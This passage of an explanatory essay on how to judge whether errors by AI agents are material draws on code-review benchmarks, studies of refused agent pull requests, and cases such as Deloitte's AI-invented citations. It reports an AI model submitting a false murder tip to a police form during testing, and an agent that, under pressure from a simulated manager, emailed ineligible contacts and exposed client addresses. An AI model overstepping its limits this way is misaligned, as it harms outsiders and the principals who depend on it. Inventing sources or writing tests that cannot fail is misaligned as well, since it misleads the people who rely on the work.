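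| Hole in unused module | No, or only without the module | None while nobody can reach the module |
| Costly design | Probably not, if a second depot is likely | None, but later changes cost more |

Of the four errors, only the misleading name does its harm by misleading a reader. A programmer who trusts it while adding invoices will fail to charge tax. A maintainer would rename the variable in seconds and accept the rest of the code, so the error is minor unless someone is about to build on that part of the program.

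Under the consequence test, the security hole has almost no weight while the module is off. But the module brings the bakery no benefit yet, and someone may switch it on next year believing that a reviewer has already approved it, much as the fleet manager trusted the van loads in an old appendix. The maintainer should also confirm that the module really is unreachable, because a web server may serve a page that no other page links to.

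The consequence test can handle the costly design if programmers' time counts as harm. Suppose there is an even chance that a second depot will be added, and that adding it would take ten extra days of work at £400 a day. The expected cost is £2,000, so a maintainer who could avoid it with one day of redesign should ask for the redesign now.

Maintainers refuse code for faults that would only show up after a later change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, in which the maintainers of open-source projects set the standards. In one task, the agent had to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly to the same place. The user sees the same text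 either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. Under the task's criteria, this is a reason to refuse the change, though a test of the program's present behaviour would not detect the fault.

The maintainer test therefore covers more of these faults. It still depends on estimates of harm, as the race condition shows.

### The race condition in numbers

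Suppose the program handles 150,000 orders a year and loses one in 50,000, or about three a year. If each lost order costs £80 for a refund and a special delivery, the expected loss is £240 a year. Fixing the fault would take half a day's work at £400 a day, or £200, so the fix would pay for itself in ten months. A reasonable maintainer might deploy the program now and fix the fault later.

Suppose the collision is 20 times rarer, at one in a million orders, but destroys the file of standing orders and costs the bakery £40,000. The bakery can then expect 0.15 collisions and a loss of £6,000 a year. The same fix would pay for itself in 12 days, so the maintainer should insist on it before deployment. The rarer fault is more serious, as the reasoning about probability and magnitude in *Basic* would suggest.

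Unlike a merger, code runs many times, and a fault in it can do harm each time. Even at a rate of one lost order in 50,000, the bakery has about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one order in a year. The rate can also rise with the number of orders. If that number doubles, each order has twice as many others to collide with, so the bakery would lose about 12 orders a year instead of three.

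The size of the loss depends on the safeguards around the code. A nightly backup might reduce the £40,000 loss to a morning's work. If the program reported each lost order, staff could re-enter it before the vans left, and the £80 loss would fall to a few minutes' wages.

A maintainer who would deploy the program despite a loss of £240 a year would probably still want to know about the race condition, if only to schedule the repair. Asking whether the maintainer would still accept the code is a but-for test, which suits a reviewer. The *TSC* threshold is lower, so under it the agent should report the race condition in both cases.

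### Nits, severity and priority

A code reviewer who writes "nit: rename this variable", where "nit" is short for nitpick, usually means that the author may ignore the comment. The label is a quick judgement of materiality by someone who knows the project. It isn't always reliable, because some reviewers write "nit" out of politeness before a comment they intend to insist on.

FrontierCode formalizes a similar distinction. For each task, a maintainer decides which criteria are blockers, meaning that failing any one of them would stop a merge. Blockers include correctness, but can also include speed or a limit on how much of the code the agent may change. Style and readability are typically not blockers. Because the maintainer classifies each criterion separately, the result is closer to a judgement of materiality than a single verdict on the whole change would be.

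Programmers who track bugs also distinguish a bug's severity, which is how bad its effect is, from its priority, which is how soon the team should fix it. If the ordering page misspells the bakery's name, the bug has low severity but high priority, because every customer sees it and the repair takes a minute. A crash that will happen only in 2040 may be severe but can wait.

Severity and priority are both different from materiality. The hole in the wholesale module is severe, but it has low priority while the module is off. It is still material to a decision to switch the module on. Priority also depends on things unrelated to the fault's importance, such as which programmers are free this week.

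### What maintainers refuse

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a comparison of automated tests with maintainers' judgement in March 2026. The comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects that grades each solution by running tests. Four active maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge each one. They would have refused about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

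To make that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know where any change came from, and accepted only 68 per cent of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68 per cent, so that a rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

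The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal:

- **Core functionality.** The change did not solve the problem, or had bugs of its own.
- **Damage to other code.** The change solved the problem but broke something else.
- **Code quality.** The code was too long, for example, or did not follow the project's standards.

The first two reasons usually point to material faults, since anyone merging a repair wants it to work without breaking the rest of the program. Poor quality is a less reliable sign, because it covers both the costly design and the misleading name. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus produced more changes whose only serious weakness was quality, and fewer that failed the tests. GPT-5 had more quality problems than the Anthropic models.

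Many refusals may have been over small points. The maintainers judged the human changes to be 90 per cent of the way to a merge on average, although they refused nearly a third of them. But small points don't explain the whole gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions. When METR counted as a success any change that the maintainer thought was more than 80 per cent finished, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

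The conditions were artificial in ways that could favour either side. The maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, and because the problems were old, they could have recognised a human change that the project had merged. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. But each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after comments. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

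The models are also old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from September 2025. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent. These scores are not comparable with METR's, because FrontierCode's tasks are different and generally require larger changes. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all can still lose points for lesser faults, so the share of mergeable solutions is at least as high as the score. Even so, the best models fail blockers on many difficult tasks.

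### Whether a refusal shows that a fault is material

METR's maintainers reviewed every change they received and explained their refusals. In ordinary projects, many pull requests get neither a review nor an explanation. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers a sample of 600 unmerged pull requests by five coding agents, of which 562 were still accessible. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examines 306 refused bug fixes from the same large collection. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", or low-value AI output.

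| Reason for refusal | Ehsani and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues | Raskin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, inactivity or no clear reason | 228 | 204 | 439 |
| Duplicate of other work, or superseded | 142 | 18 | 76 duplicates |
| Failed build or tests | 99 | 21 | 42 |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 19 | 64 incorrect |
| Licence problem or breach of AI policy | 4 | None | 141 |

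The table leaves out less common reasons, and in the slop study one pull request can have several reasons. The three studies also sort refusals differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. In all three, most refusals give little evidence of whether the code had a fault. Ehsani and colleagues attributed only 133 of the 562 refusals, or 24 per cent, to the code, even with failed builds and tests included. In the slop study, maintainers dismissed 117 pull requests because they looked AI-generated.

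A refusal is therefore weak evidence of a material fault. A duplicate may contain flawless code, and an unreviewed change may contain a serious, undetected bug. Abujadallah and colleagues found three fixes that maintainers had refused because the original bug was minor, which doesn't mean anything was wrong with the fixes.

A reason for refusing a merge can be material even if it is unrelated to how the code runs. Ehsani and colleagues found four refusals over licences or ownership, with one example being a project's requirement for a signed contributor agreement. A reasonable maintainer would care about such issues even if the program worked perfectly, because the project needs the right to distribute its code. But if a maintainer refuses all AI-written code on principle, no correction to the code could change that decision.

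Researchers who want to learn which faults are material should therefore ask maintainers about each fault separately. They could ask whether the maintainer would merge the change if that fault were the only one left. A maintainer who would merge it may still think the fault matters enough to fix later, so researchers should ask about that too.

### Faults that remain after a merge

A merge doesn't prove that the remaining faults are immaterial. Under the reasoning in *Escobar*, accepting a known fault is evidence that it is immaterial, but maintainers often merge code with faults they haven't noticed.

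Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, looked for such faults in 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. They compared each project before and after the merge using SonarQube, a program that checks code against fixed rules without running it. About 16 per cent of the fixes introduced at least one new problem. Most of the problems were "code smells", signs that code will be hard to maintain. SonarQube found 1,059 of these and only 48 bugs, but it rated 41 of the bugs "blocker", its highest severity.

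Nearly half of the bugs were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which can make a Python program stop with an error when it reaches that line. Such a bug is material if the line processes payments, but may not be if nobody uses that part of the program. The ratings can't reflect this difference because SonarQube applies the same rules to every project.

Half of the smells were rated "critical", the second-highest level. These included the most common smell, which was repeating the same text instead of storing it once. If the bakery's phone number appears in five places, someone will have to change it five times. Hardly any maintainer would delay an urgent repair to remove the repetition. The study also didn't compare the agents' fixes with human ones, so it can't show whether agents leave more of these faults than people do.

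*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and found that the odds of needing a follow-up fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10 per cent of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15 per cent of the agents' changes would. At the time of the merge, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others, so a maintainer had little warning. The 1.62 figure is an average across products that differ. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which tracked merged changes for 90 days, found that the agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

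Follow-up fixes indicate the consequences of errors better than merges do, but imperfectly. Someone may fix a harmless typo the next day, while a race condition may lose orders for years before anyone finds it.

When nobody reads the code, passing tests may be the only evidence that it works, and agents often write the tests themselves. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes agents had made to test files and found that 80 per cent had weak explicit checks of the result or none. A test without such a check may catch a crash, but not a wrong total on an invoice. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests supplied with 17 of 28 merged speed fixes also passed on the original slow code, so they could not show that the fix had worked.

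FrontierCode guards against this by running the agent's tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. The bakery could do the same for every bug fix with little extra work. For the race condition, a useful test would repeatedly save two orders at the same instant and then count the saved orders.

If the bakery lets an agent merge and deploy its own changes, no person decides whether to accept a particular fault. The relevant decision is whether to give the agent that permission, and for which parts of the program. A reasonable owner would base it on the likely consequences of all the agent's changes together, including those nobody will read. The owner might let the agent change the colours of the ordering page unsupervised, but require a person to review changes to the code that saves or deletes orders.

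## Errors in documents and emails, and readers other than the principal

If readers can't test a document's conclusion directly, the evidence is their main reason to believe it. An invented source may therefore matter even when the conclusion is right and would stay the same without that source. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte and an Australian government department disagreed about errors of this kind.

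### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or break other conditions. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system behind the framework was working as intended. Deloitte finished its 237-page report in July 2025.

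Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a law professor there, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of. He decided that it was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret", according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. Rudge alerted the media, and on 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors:

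- The report cited two books by Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five different pages.
- It cited a law journal article by Carolyn Adams that does not seem to exist either.
- It cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. The article is about automation and the conditions on welfare payments, but Deloitte used it to support a point about software design.

The report also included an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment and errors in its summary of *Amato*, a case about welfare debts that the government had calculated automatically.

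On 8 September Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, wrote to Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of its analysis and recommendations. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had also used AI to summarise a legal case and complete its citations. Deloitte now accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. Rishniw objected that Deloitte had not told the department about this additional use. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, because payment depended on a report of professional quality and because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

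Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September. The firm had fixed the citations, revised the summary of *Amato* and disclosed the AI tools it had used on the code. It wrote that the changes "do not impact, affect or change the findings and recommendations". The department published the new version, and Deloitte agreed to return the last instalment of its fee. Barbara Pocock, a senator for the Australian Greens, wanted the firm to return the whole fee.

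Deloitte was in much the same position as the bakery's AI agent, because it had delivered a document that its principal could not easily check.

### Were the errors material?

Deloitte argues that the findings are the same without the false citations. This argument is strong under a but-for test, because both versions recommend the same things, so a department that would have followed the first has no new reason to reject the second. It is also plausible because Deloitte was reviewing whether a computer system works as intended. It could find that out by examining the system, and a book on administrative justice would add little.

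Rishniw's letter complains that the department had paid for expert advice "underpinned by clear evidence", though it does not identify any finding as wrong. A report of this kind is supposed to give officials confidence in a system they can't inspect themselves, and that confidence depends partly on the report's sources. Under the *TSC* threshold, the errors could be material even if the department would have accepted every recommendation anyway, because an official deciding how far to rely on the report would want to know that it attributed invented words to a judge.

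Some of the errors were also more substantive than the badly transcribed references Deloitte first described. The summary of *Amato* was part of the text, and an official considering whether automated penalties are lawful might have relied on it. Deloitte also judged the importance of its own mistakes, through an internal review under its chief risk officer. The letter reporting the result lists the edits but not how the reviewers tested the findings.

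The refund doesn't settle whether the errors were material. Rishniw based her request on the quality the contract required and on Deloitte's breach of its own policy, and a client can have good reason to withhold payment for shoddy work even if it misleads nobody.

Deloitte used the same defence, less convincingly, for a report on health care in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes an investigation by the Independent, a local news outlet, which found that the report had used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Deloitte replied that it was making a small number of citation corrections that did not affect the findings. But if an estimate of cost-effectiveness comes from an invented paper, deleting the citation leaves the province with no reason to believe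 the estimate, even if it happens to be right.

### What a false source implies about unchecked work

The best argument for treating a false source as material is often that it makes other errors more likely. Suppose the bakery's director learns that the trade association's forecast in the memo was invented. The forecast doesn't affect the choice, because the carrier has fixed its price, but the director hasn't checked the depot's cost per delivery and now has reason to doubt it.

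Suppose one memo in ten is careless, meaning that the agent wrote it without checking its claims against their sources. An invented source appears in 30 per cent of careless memos and 1 per cent of careful ones. Among 1,000 memos, then, 30 of the 100 careless ones and nine of the 900 careful ones contain an invented source. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the director's memo is careless is:

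P(careless | invented source) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 30/39, or about 77 per cent

Suppose also that the cost per delivery is seriously wrong in 20 per cent of careless memos and 2 per cent of careful ones, whether or not they contain an invented source. Before the discovery, the chance of a seriously wrong cost was 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8 per cent. Afterwards it is 0.77 × 20 + 0.23 × 2, or about 16 per cent.

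Discovering the invented forecast can change what the director should do next. If an accountant would charge £2,000 to recalculate the cost, and a wrong cost would lose the bakery £20,000 on average, the check was worth only £760 before the discovery, which is less than the fee. It is now worth about £3,200, which is more than the fee. The invented forecast doesn't affect whether the depot is cheaper than the carrier, but it is material to the decision to sign now or check first.

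The argument fails if someone added the source in a separate step after finishing the analysis, as the arbitrator in *ARIHQ* said he had done. Carelessness about the citations then implies little about the figures, and if wrong costs are equally common whether or not the citations are sound, the chance of a wrong cost stays at 3.8 per cent. This would be the best defence of Deloitte's Australian report, because Deloitte attributed the errors to two minor publishing tasks. But the department had to take Deloitte's word for what those tasks covered. Somebody at Deloitte should also have read the finished report, and a reader who failed to notice that a book cited on five pages did not exist may have missed other errors.

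The argument also fails if someone has checked everything else that matters. Once the accountant has recalculated the depot's cost from the order database, the director can rely on that result and ignore the statistics about careless memos. A partial check helps only with the part it covers, so confirming that every remaining book exists doesn't show that Deloitte analysed the software correctly.

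A false source is weak evidence of carelessness if false sources appear in careful work nearly as often as in careless work. A misspelt street name is probably weak evidence for the same reason. So the director needs some idea of how common an error is before drawing conclusions from it.

### Citation errors in agents' research reports

Citation errors are very common in research reports by AI agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems using 20 research questions. In each system, several agents search the web, pass notes to each other and write a long report with citations. An AI judge decided whether the cited sources supported each sentence that needed a citation, and the researchers traced each failure to the agent that introduced it.

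They separated hallucinations, where an agent wrote something its own material did not support, from faults only in the citation, where the agent had supporting material but left out the citation, gave an incomplete one or relied on a note with no source. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of unsupported sentences by the share of errors that were hallucinations.

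| System | Sentences with adequate citations | Hallucinations as a share of errors | Estimated share of sentences hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

AI-Q had twice as many properly cited sentences as MS-Agent, but probably also more hallucinated ones. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its own internal notes. A reader can't use those to check a claim, but the claim may still be true. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that did not contain it. This is more dangerous than citing an invented book, because a reader who checks only that the source exists won't notice the error. A principal who wants to avoid being misled should therefore not choose between these systems by citation scores alone.

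In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. The agents that wrote research notes for it made mistakes in 71 per cent of the sentences sampled, compared with 31 per cent for the orchestrator, but many of their mistakes never reached a report. A developer may want to fix all of these mistakes, as with invalid calculations in an execution trace, but only those in the final report affect the reader.

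Even a correctly copied citation can contain an error. For example, a searching agent may invent a claim that other agents then copy accurately. A reviewer who compares the report with the notes would find no discrepancy, so they have to open the original source.

The AI judge agreed with people on 76 per cent of 50 test sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain. Hirsch and colleagues also did not consider what decision anyone would make from the reports, and they counted a missing citation for a well-known date the same as one for a figure that an investment depends on. Still, their results show that a single missing citation is little evidence of unusual carelessness in a system like AI-Q, where about two in five sentences lack adequate support. The reader should check the claims the decision depends on, whether or not they have found an error elsewhere. Developers can also reduce the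 problem with a simple instruction. In a larger test with 50 questions, telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of adequately cited sentences from 64.5 to 69.6 per cent.

### When someone else reads the email

The bakery's director both asks for the memo and acts on it, but an agent's email often goes to a customer, a supplier or a stranger, who may act on it before the director knows about it.

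A company's managers likewise write its accounts for investors to act on, and securities law defines importance from the investors' point of view. The same approach works for facts in an email. If the agent tells a customer that a loaf contains no nuts, the reasonable user is a person in the customer's position, with any allergy the customer has mentioned.

But emails differ from accounts in two ways. Directors and auditors normally examine accounts before the company publishes them, while an agent may send an email that nobody has read. And investors read accounts to make a decision, while some people who receive an email have no decision to make. A reviewer should therefore also consider whether a reasonable principal who knew of the error would have let the agent send the email. The table applies both tests to four kinds of error.

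| Error | Example | Would the recipient care? | Would the bakery have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The agent tells a customer that a walnut loaf contains no nuts | Yes, before eating it | Yes |
| Unintended commitment | It offers a café 20 per cent off for a year, when the bakery approved a month | Yes, if the bakery might not honour the offer | Yes |
| Wrong recipient | It sends the lease memo to the landlord's surveyor | The surveyor may benefit from it | Yes |
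| Message that should not have been sent | It advertises a new cake to people who have unsubscribed | Perhaps only as a nuisance | Yes |

Only the first error necessarily involves a false statement, so checking the facts in a message may miss the other three. For example, the Davos sponsorship was an unintended commitment, but every word of that agent's message could have been accurate. The surveyor's case shows most clearly why the recipient's point of view isn't enough. The memo harms the bakery by helping the surveyor make a better decision about the rent.

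The categories can overlap. In a Canadian chatbot case, a factual error cost the company nearly as much as a promise would have.

### An airline chatbot's wrong advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the discount.

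Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that the right information was on the linked page. Rivers rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

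The case was about negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless, that relying on the chatbot was reasonable and that doing so had caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. He awarded $650.88 in damages, roughly the discount the chatbot had described, plus interest and fees.

A court needs to know the customer's loss to decide how much the airline owes, but the loss is less useful for judging the chatbot's error. Another bereaved customer who read the same answer but would have flown at any price might have no loss to claim. That customer would still have received equally bad advice, and would have wanted to know the real policy before budgeting for the trip. If Air Canada had judged the answer by the complaints it received, it would have underestimated the problem, because many customers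 who lost money would never have made a claim.

The decision contains two small errors. The prices it lists for Moffatt's two tickets add up to $1,640.36, but the total it gives is $10 lower. The discounted fare for the first flight should be $464.23, but the decision gives $474.23. Together, the errors reduced Moffatt's damages by $20. They wouldn't matter to a reader deciding whether the airline was at fault, but they might matter to Moffatt.

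The ruling is weak evidence of how other courts would decide. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. The chatbot was also simpler than a modern agent because it only answered questions. An agent that could issue refunds might have made the mistake more expensive.

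### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about unsolved killings, where the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

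The website's records marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of incident, including the submission of sensitive forms, and describes the cases found as having "minimal real-world impact".

The police called the behaviour "unacceptable", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that they also complained of hearing nothing for months. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

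The tip did almost no harm because a spam filter caught it, but the model had no control over the filter and deserves no credit for that. When the model sent the message, a detective might have read it, spent hours looking for the writer and perhaps raised a family's hopes. Any detective would want to know that the writer was a program with no information about the murder. The tip was therefore material when the model sent it, just as the wrong van load was material before anyone hired a van.

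If the filter were reliable, we could expect such messages to do less harm, just as nightly backups limit the harm from a fault that destroys orders. But one blocked tip doesn't show how reliable the filter is. Before relying on it, Anthropic or the police would need to know what share of similar tips it catches, including ones with more convincing details.

The complaint about the delay makes sense even though the tip was harmless. The police did not know to look for it until Anthropic contacted them. If the tip had got through, detectives could have relied on it for 81 days without a correction. A principal whose agent has misled an outsider should therefore correct the message promptly, as a company must correct its accounts.

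Nobody should have sent the tip at all, whatever it said. An honest message saying that an AI model was testing the form would not have misled a detective, but it would still have wasted police time. Anthropic's testers could have prevented either message by requiring the model to stop before submitting a form.

### Correct emails to people who should not get them

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) measured how often an agent emails people it should not. The experiment simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and 415 fictional contacts. The agent had to send clients their quarterly results. Only 14 contacts were eligible, because recipients had to be current clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. A simulated manager then complained six times that the emails were reaching too few people, but never told the agent to include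 anyone ineligible.

The agent emailed ineligible people in four of 15 runs when its instructions stated the three conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they described its job only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. In the worst run, it emailed 220 people, 206 of them ineligible. The firm had no proof of consent for 131 of the 220, and marketing to people without their consent can carry a prison sentence in Hong Kong.

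Every email was well written and gave the correct investment return, but the list of recipients was wrong. A reviewer who read the emails one at a time would therefore have approved them all. The recipients might have deleted them, so their decisions are a poor guide to how serious the error was. The firm's managers would certainly have wanted to know about it before the agent sent the emails.

In some runs, the agent also put up to 50 addresses where every recipient could see them, which revealed the firm's clients to one another. This harms the clients even if they make no decision based on the email, so it needs the same separate check as the false accusation against the sales manager.

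Even with the conditions in its instructions, the agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs under pressure, though it usually decided against emailing them. Counting only the emails sent would understate how close it came to breaking the rules. A reviewer can find the searches in the execution trace. They are a warning about what the agent might do under slightly different instructions, but they are not errors in a deliverable, since a search sends nothing to anyone.

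Voroshilov designed the firm, wrote the manager's complaints and scored the results alone, and has a commercial interest in advising companies on AI governance. Most runs used a single model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. The experiment therefore shows that this failure can happen repeatedly, but not how often it happens in real companies.

The most direct remedy was a program that checked each recipient against the three conditions just before the agent sent an email. When the firm used this check and a log but left the conditions out of the agent's instructions, the agent tried to email ineligible people between two and 12 times per run, and the program blocked every attempt. In two runs the agent emailed nobody, not even the eligible clients. When the firm also stated the conditions in the instructions and limited the agent's searches to eligible contacts, the agent emailed all 14 eligible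 clients and nobody else in 13 of 15 runs. The bakery could use the same combination for its customer emails, because it already has the list of people who have unsubscribed.

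## How human and automated graders separate material from minor errors

When a US company finds an error in its published accounts, its managers judge whether the error is material, and its auditor has to approve their judgement. If the error is material, the company must restate the accounts and warn investors not to rely on the old ones. Otherwise it can correct the error less conspicuously in a later report, or leave it alone. The SEC sometimes asks managers to justify their judgement and later publishes the correspondence, which gives outsiders a rare view of how people judge whether their own mistakes are material.

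### What managers tell the SEC

Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (2019), studied managers' replies to 108 SEC letters about errors companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015. In most cases the managers had judged an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5 per cent of earnings. About half of the replies reported a period in which earnings were wrong by at least 23.7 per cent. Sara Lee, a food company, wrote 13 pages explaining why errors above 5 per cent in several periods would not have influenced a reasonable person, and the SEC asked no further questions.

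The managers seldom hid these percentages, but they often argued that earnings in the period were unusually low, which makes any error look large. This can be a good argument. An error of $1 million is half the earnings of a company that earns $2 million in a year, but investors may not care if the company normally earns $100 million. Low or break-even earnings accounted for about half of the periods above 5 per cent. But when Acito and colleagues compared the periods that managers called unusual with other periods, they found between 17 and 26 per cent of the claims suspect. The SEC challenged none of those claims, and it challenged only about 16 per cent of the replies on any ground.

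The managers were no stricter about the circumstances of an error. In about 40 per cent of the replies, they acknowledged that at least one of the nine considerations in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 pointed towards materiality, but still concluded that the error was immaterial.

The SEC was more likely to ask about large and complicated errors, so these figures don't describe ordinary ones. Managers may also have improved their reasoning after the SEC asked for it.

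Managers typically compare an error with several benchmarks, such as earnings, total assets and the affected line of the accounts, while auditors generally use one benchmark based on earnings. The manuals of six of the eight largest audit firms expect, suggest or require 5 per cent of pre-tax income. But auditors had to approve the managers' judgements, so they too must often have accepted errors above that figure. None of this evidence includes the opinions of investors, whose decisions the test is supposed to be about.

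In an earlier study, *Materiality Decisions and the Correction of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson found that what other companies had already done also appeared to play a major role in how companies corrected accounting errors. The SEC's acting chief accountant, Paul Munter, later criticised the argument that an error was unintentional because it reflected a widely held view. He said that a lack of intent is not persuasive evidence that an error is immaterial, according to Thomson Reuters' *Top SEC Accountant Continues Focus on Materiality Assessment of Financial Reporting Errors* (2022).

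Andrew Acito explains in Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal* that if a regulator challenges doubtful judgements too often, managers might become too cautious and make unnecessary restatements. The bakery faces the same choice when it decides how often to object to an agent's missing warnings. But it doesn't have to let the agent or its vendor decide which errors are immaterial.

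### Experts who rate a model's failures

In *GDPval*, experts compared GPT-5's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues then asked other experts to rate how severe the failures were in the GPT-5 deliverables that lost the comparison. The middle two percentages in the table are calculated by subtraction from the published ones.

| Rating | Meaning | Approximate share |
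|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis | 3% |
| Bad | Unfit for use, but not dangerous | 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, though the professional's work was better | 48% |
| Model better | The second expert preferred GPT-5's work | 23% |

The last row shows that in nearly a quarter of the ratings, the second expert thought the deliverable should have won. This is about what one would expect, since experts in the study agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time. Some of the failures attributed to GPT-5 were therefore differences of opinion. METR found a similar inconsistency when maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged.

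If experts disagree this often about which of two deliverables is better, one expert's opinion of how bad a deliverable is should count as weak evidence. Mistaken ratings distort the rarest category most. If experts mistakenly called one harmless deliverable in 100 catastrophic, about a third of the catastrophic ratings would be mistakes. Experts may agree more readily about a dangerous diagnosis than about a poor layout, but the percentages don't show whether they do.

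The categories also apply to whole deliverables, so they don't suit a single material error well. Suppose the bakery's memo is clear and well organised but recommends the wrong carrier. The memo isn't dangerous, and it isn't rambling, irrelevant or incoherent like the examples of "bad" work. An expert could reasonably rate it "acceptable but subpar", although following it would cost the bakery money every year. The experts also rated only losing deliverables, so the table omits any material errors in the winning ones.

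Even rare mistakes can cost more than using AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the saving if a professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result, and does the work themselves if it isn't good enough. Their averages imply a saving of about $54 on a task that would otherwise cost $361. They note that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If one such mistake got past the review in every 100 tasks, an average cost of $5,400 per mistake would cancel the saving.

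### Averages, weights and gates

Most automated grading breaks a task into separate checks, so an error's importance depends on how the grader combines the results. Suppose a grader applies ten checks to the bakery's memo. One is that the depot's cost per delivery is exactly right, and the other nine cover small matters such as spelling and the vans. The table compares four memos under four ways of scoring:

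- A plain average counts every check equally.
- A weighted average counts the cost check four times.
- A gate gives zero if the cost check fails, and otherwise the plain average.
- A ceiling limits the score to 40 if the cost check fails.

| Faults in the memo | Plain average | Weighted average | Gate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost is £6.00 instead of £6.41 | 90 | 69 | 0 | 40 |
| Three small slips | 70 | 77 | 70 | 70 |
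| Five small slips | 50 | 62 | 50 | 50 |
| Cost is £6.42 instead of £6.41 | 90 | 69 | 0 | 40 |

The plain average ranks the memo with the wrong recommendation above both memos with small slips. Giving the cost check more weight moves that memo below the one with three slips, but not the one with five. The gate and the ceiling can both guarantee that a material error outweighs the other checks, which no fixed weight can do when there are enough small checks.

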